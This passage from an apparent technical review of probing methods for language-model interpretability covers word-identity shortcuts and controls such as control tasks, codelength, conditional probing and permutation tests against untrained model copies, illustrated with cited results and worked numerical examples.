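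Failures occurred at all depths but were most frequent in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to read. Models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together did almost perfectly when the altered sentence named a different person or place, but much worse when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

The effect also appears in tools that rely on hidden states. BERTScore scores a summary by comparing its hidden states with those of a reference summary. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on texts that reused the words of a news article without conveying its content. In 64% of 500 cases, such a text scored at least as high as the real summary. Shared words can evidently influence similarity at layers where a linear probe identifies them poorly, so low token-identity accuracy does not rule out a word-based shortcut.

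### Testing syntax probes on nonsense words

One way to remove familiar words from a test is to replace them with invented ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) did this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* for probes that predict a sentence's parse tree. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with made-up words that look English and have regular endings. A plural noun such as "letters" might become "throlls". They kept words like "the" and "of", so the grammar of each sentence was still clear.

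They trained two probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both normal sentences and the altered ones. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, a perceptron probe, learns the same kind of distance between words but is trained directly to predict the correct tree.

With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines. The probe on BERT scored 20.4 points higher than one on FastText vectors combined with position vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding words.

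Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

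These baselines do well because the task allows few answers. An unlabeled, undirected tree over *n* words can take *n*^(*n*−2) forms, or only 125 for a five-word sentence, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, the same sentence would have over a billion possible trees.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning. Memorised word identity is another possible explanation, because replacing a word removes both its meaning and its identity. A third is that the invented words are unfamiliar to the language model. Its tokenizer splits them into unusual sequences of subwords, and the resulting hidden states may be poor even if the model represents the grammar of normal sentences well. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, since the probes may be at fault. They wanted to train the probes on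 nonsense sentences too but had too few invented words.

Testing an untrained BERT in the same way would help separate these causes. In a fully random model, "throlls" and "letters" are both represented by random subword vectors that carry no learned meaning. A drop in accuracy on this model would show how much the probe loses when it can no longer use words from its training data. A much larger drop on the trained model would point to lost meaning or unfamiliar input.

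### A shortcut in image patches

The same kind of shortcut occurs in probes on images. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, studied models that take both images and text, using generated diagrams of five labelled shapes, called nodes, joined by arrows. They trained one probe to predict the colour of node A from the hidden state of a single patch, a small square of the image.

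In some regions, the first version of this probe was right 100% of the time because it reported the colour of whatever patch it received. On a patch that showed part of node A, that colour was the correct answer, even though the probe had not checked whether the node was A. Yoshida and colleagues found similar shortcuts in all 11 properties they studied, including ones based on shape and position.

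A patch's colour can inflate probe accuracy here, as word identity does in text. An untrained copy of the image model would probably preserve colour too, so testing a probe on that copy could reveal the inflation.

Yoshida and colleagues instead changed the training data by adding an equal number of diagrams without node A, labelled "absent". A diagram with a red patch could now be labelled "red" or "absent", so the probe had to determine whether node A was present before predicting its colour. They report that this resolved the problem in their experiments.

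### Splits without shared words

For text, the simplest remedy is to put each word in either the training set or the test set, but not both, as Acs and colleagues did with their target words. The score then reflects how well the probe applies what it learned to words it wasn't trained on.

Such a split still leaves shared endings such as "-ed" for the probe to memorise. A stricter split would put all words with the same last subword on the same side. The probe might then train on regular verbs like "walked" and be tested on irregular ones like "sang". It should have little basis for its predictions with a fully random model, but should still predict well with a trained model that represents the past tense independently of spelling.

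Splitting the data by word doesn't suit every task. English has few articles, for example, so putting "the" in the training set and "a" in the test set would make the test very unnatural. The score also no longer measures accuracy on ordinary text, where most words appear in the training data, and it can't show whether a probe uses context for those words.

### Ambiguous words

Words with more than one label offer a direct test of whether a probe uses context. If "read" occurs equally often in the past and the present in both training and test data, a lookup table that assigns each word one label gets exactly half of the cases right. Any higher score must come from something other than the word's identity. More training data does not help the lookup table, because the word alone carries no information about its label.

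The balance has to hold for each word separately. A dataset with equal numbers of past and present verbs can still have some verbs that are always past and others that are always present, and the word-only baseline would then reach 100% accuracy.

Suitable examples can be scarce, as they are in the treebanks Acs and colleagues used. Balanced ambiguous words also prevent a probe from using only the target word's identity as a shortcut; it can still use neighbouring words, such as "yesterday" after "read". Using different time expressions in the training and test sentences would make those neighbouring words less useful to the probe.

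### Filtering memorisable items

Filtering requires the least work, because a researcher can apply it to an existing dataset without training a new probe, but the result depends on the filter. Suppose "read" occurred 30 times as past tense and 10 times as present tense in the training data. A filter that removes only words with a single training label keeps every test occurrence of "read". A filter that removes any word-label pair found in training discards them all, including the present-tense cases that a probe would get wrong if it had only memorised each word's most frequent label.

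The first filter is better for testing whether a probe uses context, and the second for testing new words and new uses. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by reporting accuracy separately for words seen with one label, words seen with several, and unseen words, as in the worked example. This also shows how many items each score is based on. In the Penn Treebank, removing 97.1% of the 56,684 test items leaves about 1,600, which is enough for a reliable average but may be too few to measure accuracy on rare parts of speech.

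Filtering also leaves the training data unchanged, so the probe can still memorise individual words. Its low score on the remaining items may partly reflect that memorising was mostly enough to fit the training data. Training on balanced ambiguous words, or adding cases labelled "absent" as Yoshida and colleagues did, makes memorising less effective during training.

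## Which other controls separate what the model learned from what the probe memorised?

The most direct way to detect a word-identity shortcut is to give a second probe only the word and measure how much the hidden state adds. Control tasks and codelength are less direct because they measure how easily a probe could memorise words, rather than whether it did on the real task. Recent papers also use shuffled labels and random projections, but these don't detect the shortcut.

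| Control | What changes | Does it catch a word-identity shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Each word gets a random label | Partly |
| Codelength | The score counts bits instead of correct answers | Partly |
| Control function, layer-0 probe or text-only classifier | The probe sees words without context | Yes |
| Conditional probing | The probe sees the word's own vector as well as the hidden state | Yes |
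| Subnetwork probe | The probe consists mostly of the model's own weights | No |
| Shuffled labels | Each example gets another example's label | No |
| Random projection | The probe sees a compressed hidden state | No |

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the hidden states and the type of probe but change the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "walked" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by learning which label belongs to each word. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

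The measure they derive from this is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first LSTM layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
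| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe is more selective because it has fewer parameters for memorising arbitrary word-label pairs. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 parameters, while the probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. If words with the same tag have similar vectors, one weighted sum can identify thousands of them, but this doesn't work for random labels. By Cover's count, a linear probe on vectors of this length can fit a random two-way labelling of only about 2,000 words. It still reaches 71.2% on the control task, presumably because a few thousand common words make up most of the text.

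Using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences made the larger probes more selective with little loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this LSTM reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6, versus 31.4 for the second layer. They infer that the probe on the second layer relies less on word identity, so more of its accuracy must come from what ELMo learned.

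That inference is plausible but indirect. Nearly all of the 10.8-point difference comes from the control task, on which the probe scored 75.7% with the untrained LSTM and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. A probe that can still memorise labels for most of the words in running text could also use word identity for much of its real tagging. Control-task labels also don't depend on neighbouring words, so a probe that learns that the word after "the" is usually a noun does better on the real task but not on the control task, which raises its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property.

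*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Its own probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the paper pointed the other way. If control-task accuracy came only from the probe, the same probe should do equally well on any model's hidden states. But in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on the control task across three sets of vectors.

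Researchers can adapt the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the second control, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The underlying scores are AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

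The word-identity version of the second control would shuffle labels among the occurrences of each word. If "read" occurs 30 times in the past tense and 10 times in the present, it would still have 30 past labels and 10 present ones, but the labels would no longer match the sentences. A lookup table from words to labels would do about as well as before, so any drop in the probe's accuracy must come from losing the link between context and label. This is a stricter test than giving each word a random label, but it needs enough ambiguous words.

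### Codelength

Accuracy measures how good a probe is after training, regardless of how much data it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with codelength, the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

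In the online version, sender and receiver start without a trained probe. The first 0.1% of the labels cost log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until all the labels are sent. The total is

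codelength = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in portion *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and *p*ᵢ is the probability according to the probe trained on the first *i* portions.

Suppose a dataset has 1,600 verbs, each labelled "past" or "present". The table shows invented costs for a trained and an untrained encoder.

| Labels sent | Trained, bits per label | Trained, total | Untrained, bits per label | Untrained, total |
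|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.20 | 160 |
| All | | 350 | | 670 |

After training on all 1,600 labels, the two probes might classify 96% and 95% of new verbs correctly. Despite this, the untrained encoder needs nearly twice as many bits, because its probe had to be trained on most of the verbs before it could predict well.

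Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same random-layers control as Tenney and colleagues. The table gives results for the first LSTM layer, with online codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, random layer | Accuracy, trained layer | Codelength, embedding layer | Codelength, random layer | Codelength, trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 95.7% | 97.8% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
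| Phrase types | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical links | 90.3% | 94.0% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4% | 91.9% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.7% | 92.9% | 60 | 65 | 51 |

On parts of speech, the random layer's accuracy is only 2.1 points lower than the trained layer's, but its codelength is 53% longer. The accuracies look similar mainly because both are close to 100%. Comparing error rates would also have revealed the gap, since the random layer makes almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%). On phrase types, codelength shows a larger gap than error rate does, as the random layer needs 90% more bits but makes only 65% more errors.

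Voita and Titov also write that random layers gain less than half as much from context as trained ones. For the first layer, this is true if the gain is measured by the factor by which the online code compresses the labels, but not if it is measured in bits saved. On parts of speech, the random layer saves 168,000 bits compared with the embedding layer, and the trained layer saves 270,000.

Codelength is most clearly better than accuracy on control tasks. A probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's embedding layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but none had a shorter codelength for the random tags.

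A second version of the method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and removes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units when trained on real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on random ones. The two versions gave similar results, even though one penalises needing more data and the other penalises needing a larger probe.

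Codelength reveals a word-identity shortcut only if the probe needs many examples to memorise the words. In a dataset with 50 different verbs, each always in the same tense, a probe on an untrained model could memorise them after a few hundred examples and then encode the remaining labels in few bits. The codelength would be short even though the probe had learned only which label goes with each verb.

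### The information argument

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, contains an argument that challenges all of these comparisons. They define what a hidden state reveals about a label as mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *T* is the label, *R* is the hidden state, *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known.

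A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and computation cannot add information, so the hidden states can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

The proof does not depend on training. If we ignore rounding, as Pimentel and colleagues do, random weights almost certainly give different sentences different hidden states too. A trained and an untrained model then contain exactly the same information about the grammar of a sentence. Word order leaves only faint traces in an untrained BERT, but the strength of a trace does not affect mutual information. The two models can differ only in how easily a probe can extract the information.

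Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's average loss in bits per label cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so a probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding the property, so they see no reason to prefer linear or selective probes. They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although learning words is part of learning a language, and that random labels remove all ambiguity. A lookup table with no learned parameters is therefore the best possible solution to a control task.

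Instead, they propose control functions, which alter the vectors and leave the labels alone. A control function *c* replaces each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word. The difference is the gain:

gain = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

They estimated it for mBERT in 11 languages with two control functions. One used FastText vectors. The other gave each word its own vector, which started random and was trained together with the probe, so it contained only word identity and what the probe's labels taught it. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained.

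| Language | Words in training data | No input | Word identity only | FastText | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Word identity alone removes about 90% of the uncertainty in Czech and half of it in Tamil. The gain over this control is largest in Tamil, at 0.99 bits, but it is probably weak evidence that mBERT uses context there. Tamil has so little training data that many test words are new to the probe, and mBERT's vectors, unlike the control's, help with these words. FastText, which also ignores context, does even better than mBERT in Tamil. A control function based on word identity therefore detects the word-identity shortcut, but the gain over it reflects both the use of context and generalisation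 to unseen words.

mBERT beat FastText in only five of the 11 languages on parts of speech. On grammatical links between words, it beat FastText in all of them, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In theory, a gain can never be negative. The negative gains for Turkish and Tamil occur because a probe with limited data cannot extract everything the hidden states contain. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

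*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as long as the control is random, and recommends either one over the probe's uncorrected score. FastText vectors are trained, so a comparison with them does not meet the randomness condition.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more fundamental reply, that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. Its example is an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original, although finding the topic without the key would take an enormous amount of computation. A model that gave every sentence its own serial number would also match BERT in mutual information. According to the paper, a model does something useful when it makes a property easier to predict, and probes should measure this.

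This is the better way to interpret an untrained baseline. The information argument is correct, but it only rules out the claim that training adds information about the sentence. Most probing studies are about whether training makes the grammar easier to read from the hidden states, which the argument doesn't settle.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues measure what a probe of a chosen type can predict from a vector, which they call usable information. If *V* is the set of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, the remaining uncertainty *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest average log loss, in bits per label, that any probe in *V* can reach. A trained and an untrained model can differ in this measure because a linear probe cannot undo arbitrary computations.

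Most studies train one probe on the hidden state and another on a baseline, then subtract:

score(hidden state) − score(baseline)

Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline:

score(baseline + hidden state) − score(baseline + zeros)

Here "+" means joining two vectors end to end, and the zeros are a placeholder that keeps the input the same length. In terms of usable information, this estimates

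*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

where *Y* is the label, *B* the baseline vector and *R* the hidden state.

Suppose a probe on the embedding layer predicts tense correctly for 90% of verbs, while a probe on a hidden state that has lost the verb but retains "yesterday" scores 60%. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −30 points, which suggests that the hidden state adds nothing. Conditional probing instead measures how much accuracy improves when the probe gets both vectors rather than the embedding alone. If the probe with both vectors reaches 96%, the improvement is 6 points, which is what the context contributes.

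Subtracting the untrained baseline removes too much when training makes words harder to recover. Conditional probing solves this problem by always giving the probe the word, so discarding the word doesn't lower the model's score.

Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding layer as the baseline and linear probes on five tasks. On coarse parts of speech, ELMo's first LSTM layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 with ordinary subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. Half of the first layer's apparent advantage thus came from information already in the embedding layer. With ordinary subtraction, RoBERTa's later layers appeared to lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose mostly what the embedding layer already provides, while the information added by context persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment,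 both methods gave the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

A positive score does not prove that training produced the extra information, because an untrained layer also mixes in neighbouring words, and its random feed-forward networks compute functions of the word that a linear probe cannot. Wieting and Kiela found that expanding word vectors with a random matrix can improve a classifier. A researcher should therefore also calculate the conditional score for an untrained model, or use the untrained model's hidden state as the baseline *B*. The second option would measure what the trained hidden state adds to what the probe can get from random layers, but Hewitt and colleagues did not try it.

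### Subnetwork probes and harder test sets

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tried to leave the probe less room to learn by itself. They search for a part of the model that already performs the task, by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the others as they are. Only a small output classifier is new. The search trains an on/off mask *Z* for the weights φ by minimising

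prediction error with weights φ × *Z* + λ × (share of weights kept)

where λ controls how strongly the search favours small subnetworks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the same method to study how models handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The table compares subnetworks of BERT-base with an ordinary probe with one hidden layer. The scores are accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, the share of words correctly linked and labelled for parsing, and F1 for named-entity recognition.

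| Task and probe | Trained | Random layers | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, ordinary probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, ordinary probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, ordinary probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that subnetwork probes find more in trained models than ordinary probes do and learn less on their own. Their results support the first claim on all three tasks, but clearly support the second only for names in the fully random model. On parts of speech, the subnetwork probes score higher than the ordinary probe on both untrained models, so the method does not remove the word-identity shortcut. Its advantage is a wider gap between the trained model and the random-layers model, which grows from 22.6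 to 32.6 points on parsing.

The remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers in the random-layers model, whereas in the trained model those for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for parsing and names. A weakness of the approach is that removing weights changes what the model computes, so a subnetwork may do something the complete model never does.

Another control changes the test data, as filtering out memorisable items does. In 2021, Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed extrapolation splits, in which the test examples are deliberately harder than the training examples. For instance, a probe could be trained only on words with their most common label and tested on the same words with a less common one. A probe that had only memorised each word's training label would get every test item wrong. But a probe might also fail because the training data gave it no reason to use context,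 even if the hidden states contained the information it needed.

### Shuffled labels, random projections and text-only classifiers

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models assign blame, uses three controls together. The study trained linear probes on five models to predict facts about a character in a story, such as whether the character acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. In the larger models, probes for intention and obligation reached close to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

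The first control shuffles the training labels across all examples. Probes trained this way stayed near chance, which rules out an effect of unbalanced labels or of the fitting procedure. This control cannot rule out a word-based shortcut. If the word "deliberately" appears mostly in stories about intentional acts, the real probe can rely on that word, but shuffling breaks the link between the word and the label, so the control probe fails anyway. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem by giving every occurrence of a word the same label.

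The second control multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that compresses it to 64 numbers. The full hidden states generally did better. But a random projection still keeps part of each kind of information in the hidden state, including word identity, so Yu and colleagues rightly describe it as a comparison with compressed vectors and not as a chance baseline.

Only the third control, a text-only classifier, tests for surface cues. It uses counts of character sequences from the story, with rare sequences weighted more heavily. The probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results for the two smaller models were less consistent.

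This classifier received only the story, while the main probes read a hidden state computed after the model had written out its reasoning. The probes could therefore have relied on words in the reasoning, such as "on purpose". Yu and colleagues also probed the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and average accuracy there was slightly higher (73.8% against 71.1%), so the reasoning text can't be the main source of the probes' accuracy. They also reduced the risk of memorised plots by testing probes for the constructed stories on types of scenario absent from the training data.

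A text-only classifier is limited by its features. Character counts capture which words and endings occur but little about how they combine, so a probe can beat the classifier by using word combinations that have nothing to do with the property.

### Layer-0 probes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used the embedding layer to test a claim that language models can report on their own internal states. In the original experiment, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as that a man who worked in Paris had worked in London. They used the model's hidden states to calculate how strongly it represented the true and the false answer, and sorted these strengths into three classes. Then they asked the model to predict the classes from examples.

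Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the same classes from the layer-0 vectors of just two names, such as the man's name and "London". The table shows the probes' accuracy on a test set where guessing would score 33%.

| Model and answer | Model's own predictions | Layer-0 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, true answer | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3-70B, false answer | 39% | 51% |
| Gemma 3-27B, true answer | 45% | 53% |
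| Gemma 3-27B, false answer | 41% | 50% |

The probes had no information about the rest of the prompt, yet they did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classes reflect simple properties, such as how common a name is. The models' success is therefore no longer evidence that they inspected their own hidden states, although the probe results do not prove that the models relied on the names.

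A layer-0 probe reveals word-identity shortcuts because its input contains nothing about context. In a trained model, though, layer 0 also contains what the model learned about words, perhaps including how frequent they are, so subtracting the layer-0 probe's score removes that knowledge too. Isolating word identity requires a fully random embedding layer or the word-identity vectors of Pimentel and colleagues.

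### When the correction is noisier than the effect

Layer-0 accuracy is also an unreliable estimate of how much surface cues contribute at later layers. Braun (2026) encountered this problem in *Excess Separability* while testing whether models had seen benchmark questions during training. A probe learns to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model should never have seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can succeed even if the model saw neither. Braun therefore requires both a control task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the sets.

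In six tests on real models, Braun found that surface differences are not equally easy to read at every layer, so subtracting the layer-0 score throughout is unreliable. The baseline accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points between layers when the two sets came from different periods, and the variation increased with the size of the surface differences (a correlation of 0.87). Word identity probably behaves similarly, since Rizwan and colleagues found that it becomes harder to read in the middle layers and then somewhat easier again.

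Braun's solution was to estimate the baseline separately for each layer, but the estimates were noisy. When he repeated them with different random splits of the data, they varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution he used to judge significance. The *p*-value of his only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once he accounted for this. An untrained model's score also varies with the random seed, so a small gap between a trained model and one untrained copy is unreliable for the same reason.

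## How can untrained copies be turned into a statistical test?

A researcher can create many untrained copies, train the same probe on each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained model. If none of 100 copies does, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues proposed this test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). When they applied it to sentiment probes on BERT, the probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the probes on the untrained copies.

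### The salmon in the scanner

The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Such an analysis tests thousands of small brain volumes separately, so with 8,000 volumes and a significance threshold of 0.001, about eight would pass by chance.

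Méloux and colleagues see the same problem in AI interpretability, where probes and other methods give plausible results on networks with random weights. The salmon and the untrained transformer both lack what the analysis is meant to detect, so either can serve as a null model. The salmon's active regions were noise, which a correction for the number of tests is designed to remove. But that correction doesn't help with a probe on an untrained transformer, because the probe picks up a real signal, which words are in the input, and will pick it up again in new data.

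The test is based on a proposal to treat every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. For a linear probe, the question is which label each new input has, the allowed explanations are all linear functions of the hidden state, and the error measure is the classification loss.

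Méloux and colleagues trace most false findings to tasks in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In their smallest example, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Switching off one node changes nothing, so the evidence fits either "A produces the output" or "B produces the output". Forcing each node on or off separately shows that both affect the output. Probe accuracy is similarly ambiguous because it may reflect learned grammar or memorised words. The test addresses one rival explanation, that random weights would have been enough to reach the same accuracy.

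### The test, step by step

1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and calculate it for the trained model.
2. Create *B* untrained copies, each from a different random seed.
3. Train a new probe on each copy, with the same sentences, labels and settings, and calculate its score.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1).

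If the trained model were just another random draw, all *B* + 1 scores would come from the same distribution, and each would be equally likely to be the highest. The trained model would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1), which is why *p* cannot be lower than that. Without the added 1, the formula would give *p* = 0 whenever no copy reached the trained model's score, which is more certainty than a finite number of copies can provide.

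The p-value depends only on how the scores rank. An effect size measures how far the trained model is from the copies:

*Z* = (trained score − average of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies

Suppose probes on 100 untrained copies average 78.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best copy reaches 81.6%, and the majority baseline is 50%. The table shows four possible results for the trained model. The last column divides the average copy's gain over the majority baseline by the trained model's gain over the same baseline.

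| Trained model | Copies at or above it | *p* | *Z* | Share of the gain without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 25 | 26/101 = 0.26 | 0.7 | 97% |
| 80.5% | 4 | 5/101 = 0.0495 | 1.7 | 92% |
| 84.0% | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 90.0% | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 | 8.0 | 70% |

The last two results have the same p-value because 100 copies cannot produce a smaller one. *Z* distinguishes them, but it can be misleading when the copies' scores barely vary. If the standard deviation of those scores were 0.1 points, a lead of one point would give a *Z* of 10. Researchers should therefore report the lead in points as well.

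### Why one random seed is not enough

With a single untrained copy, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, since a model that had learned nothing would still beat the copy half the time. In the example above, it would win by 2 points or more in about 17% of cases. One copy also gives no estimate of how much scores vary between copies, so a researcher cannot tell whether a lead of 3 points is large.

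The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 copies and slightly lower with 20. Méloux and colleagues point out that the test is valid for any number of copies, and that the number only limits how small the p-value can get. More copies also make *Z* more reliable. For roughly normal scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16% with 20 copies and 7% with 100.

Acs and colleagues ran their untrained models only once, but the 23-point gap between trained and fully random mBERT is probably real, because results would have to vary enormously between seeds to produce it.

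Probe accuracy varies with the choice of sentences as well as the random seed. The trained model and all its copies read the same sentences, and a different sample might raise the accuracy of one relative to the other. At 80% accuracy on 200 test sentences, the choice of sentences alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data too, which takes little extra computation because researchers can reuse the stored hidden states.

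Testing every layer brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. If 12 layers gave independent results, a model that had learned nothing would still pass at least one test at the 0.05 level 46% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true rate is lower, but it is still above 5%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, but then even a trained model that beats every untrained copy can pass only if there are at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each copy's best layer requires fewer copies, because it gives a single p-value.

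The test only limits how often false positives occur, and only for one comparison at a time. Méloux and colleagues' claim that, with full re-initialisation, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" is therefore too strong.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 untrained copies for each. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest.

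In the first task, a linear probe used the average of a BERT-base layer's hidden states to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The dataset had 1,000 examples. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the untrained copies. With 20 copies, the p-value is below 0.05 only if the trained model beats them all, so at that threshold, the result means that at every layer at least one untrained copy matched or beat trained BERT. However, the trained model's effect size rose towards the later layers.

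Word identity would explain why the untrained copies did so well. Averaging random word vectors preserves some information about which words a review contains, and words like "excellent" and "awful" are often enough to classify it. A test with 20 copies and 1,000 examples can miss a modest advantage from training, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. The middle layers of trained BERT were significantly better than the untrained copies, but the first and last layers were not. The effect sizes were also much smaller than in the comparison with the majority baseline.

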